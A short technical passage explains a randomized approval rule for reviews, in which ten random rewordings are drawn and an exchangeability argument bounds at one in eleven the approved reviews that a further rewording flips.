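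The TVs support another rule that works on average. For each review, an operator could draw ten fresh random rewordings and approve the review only if all ten TVs are below half the review's gap. The next random rewording can flip an approved review only if its TV is at least half the gap, which makes it larger than the other ten. Each of the 11 rewordings is equally likely to have the largest TV, so on average at most one review in 11 is both approved and flipped by the next rewording.
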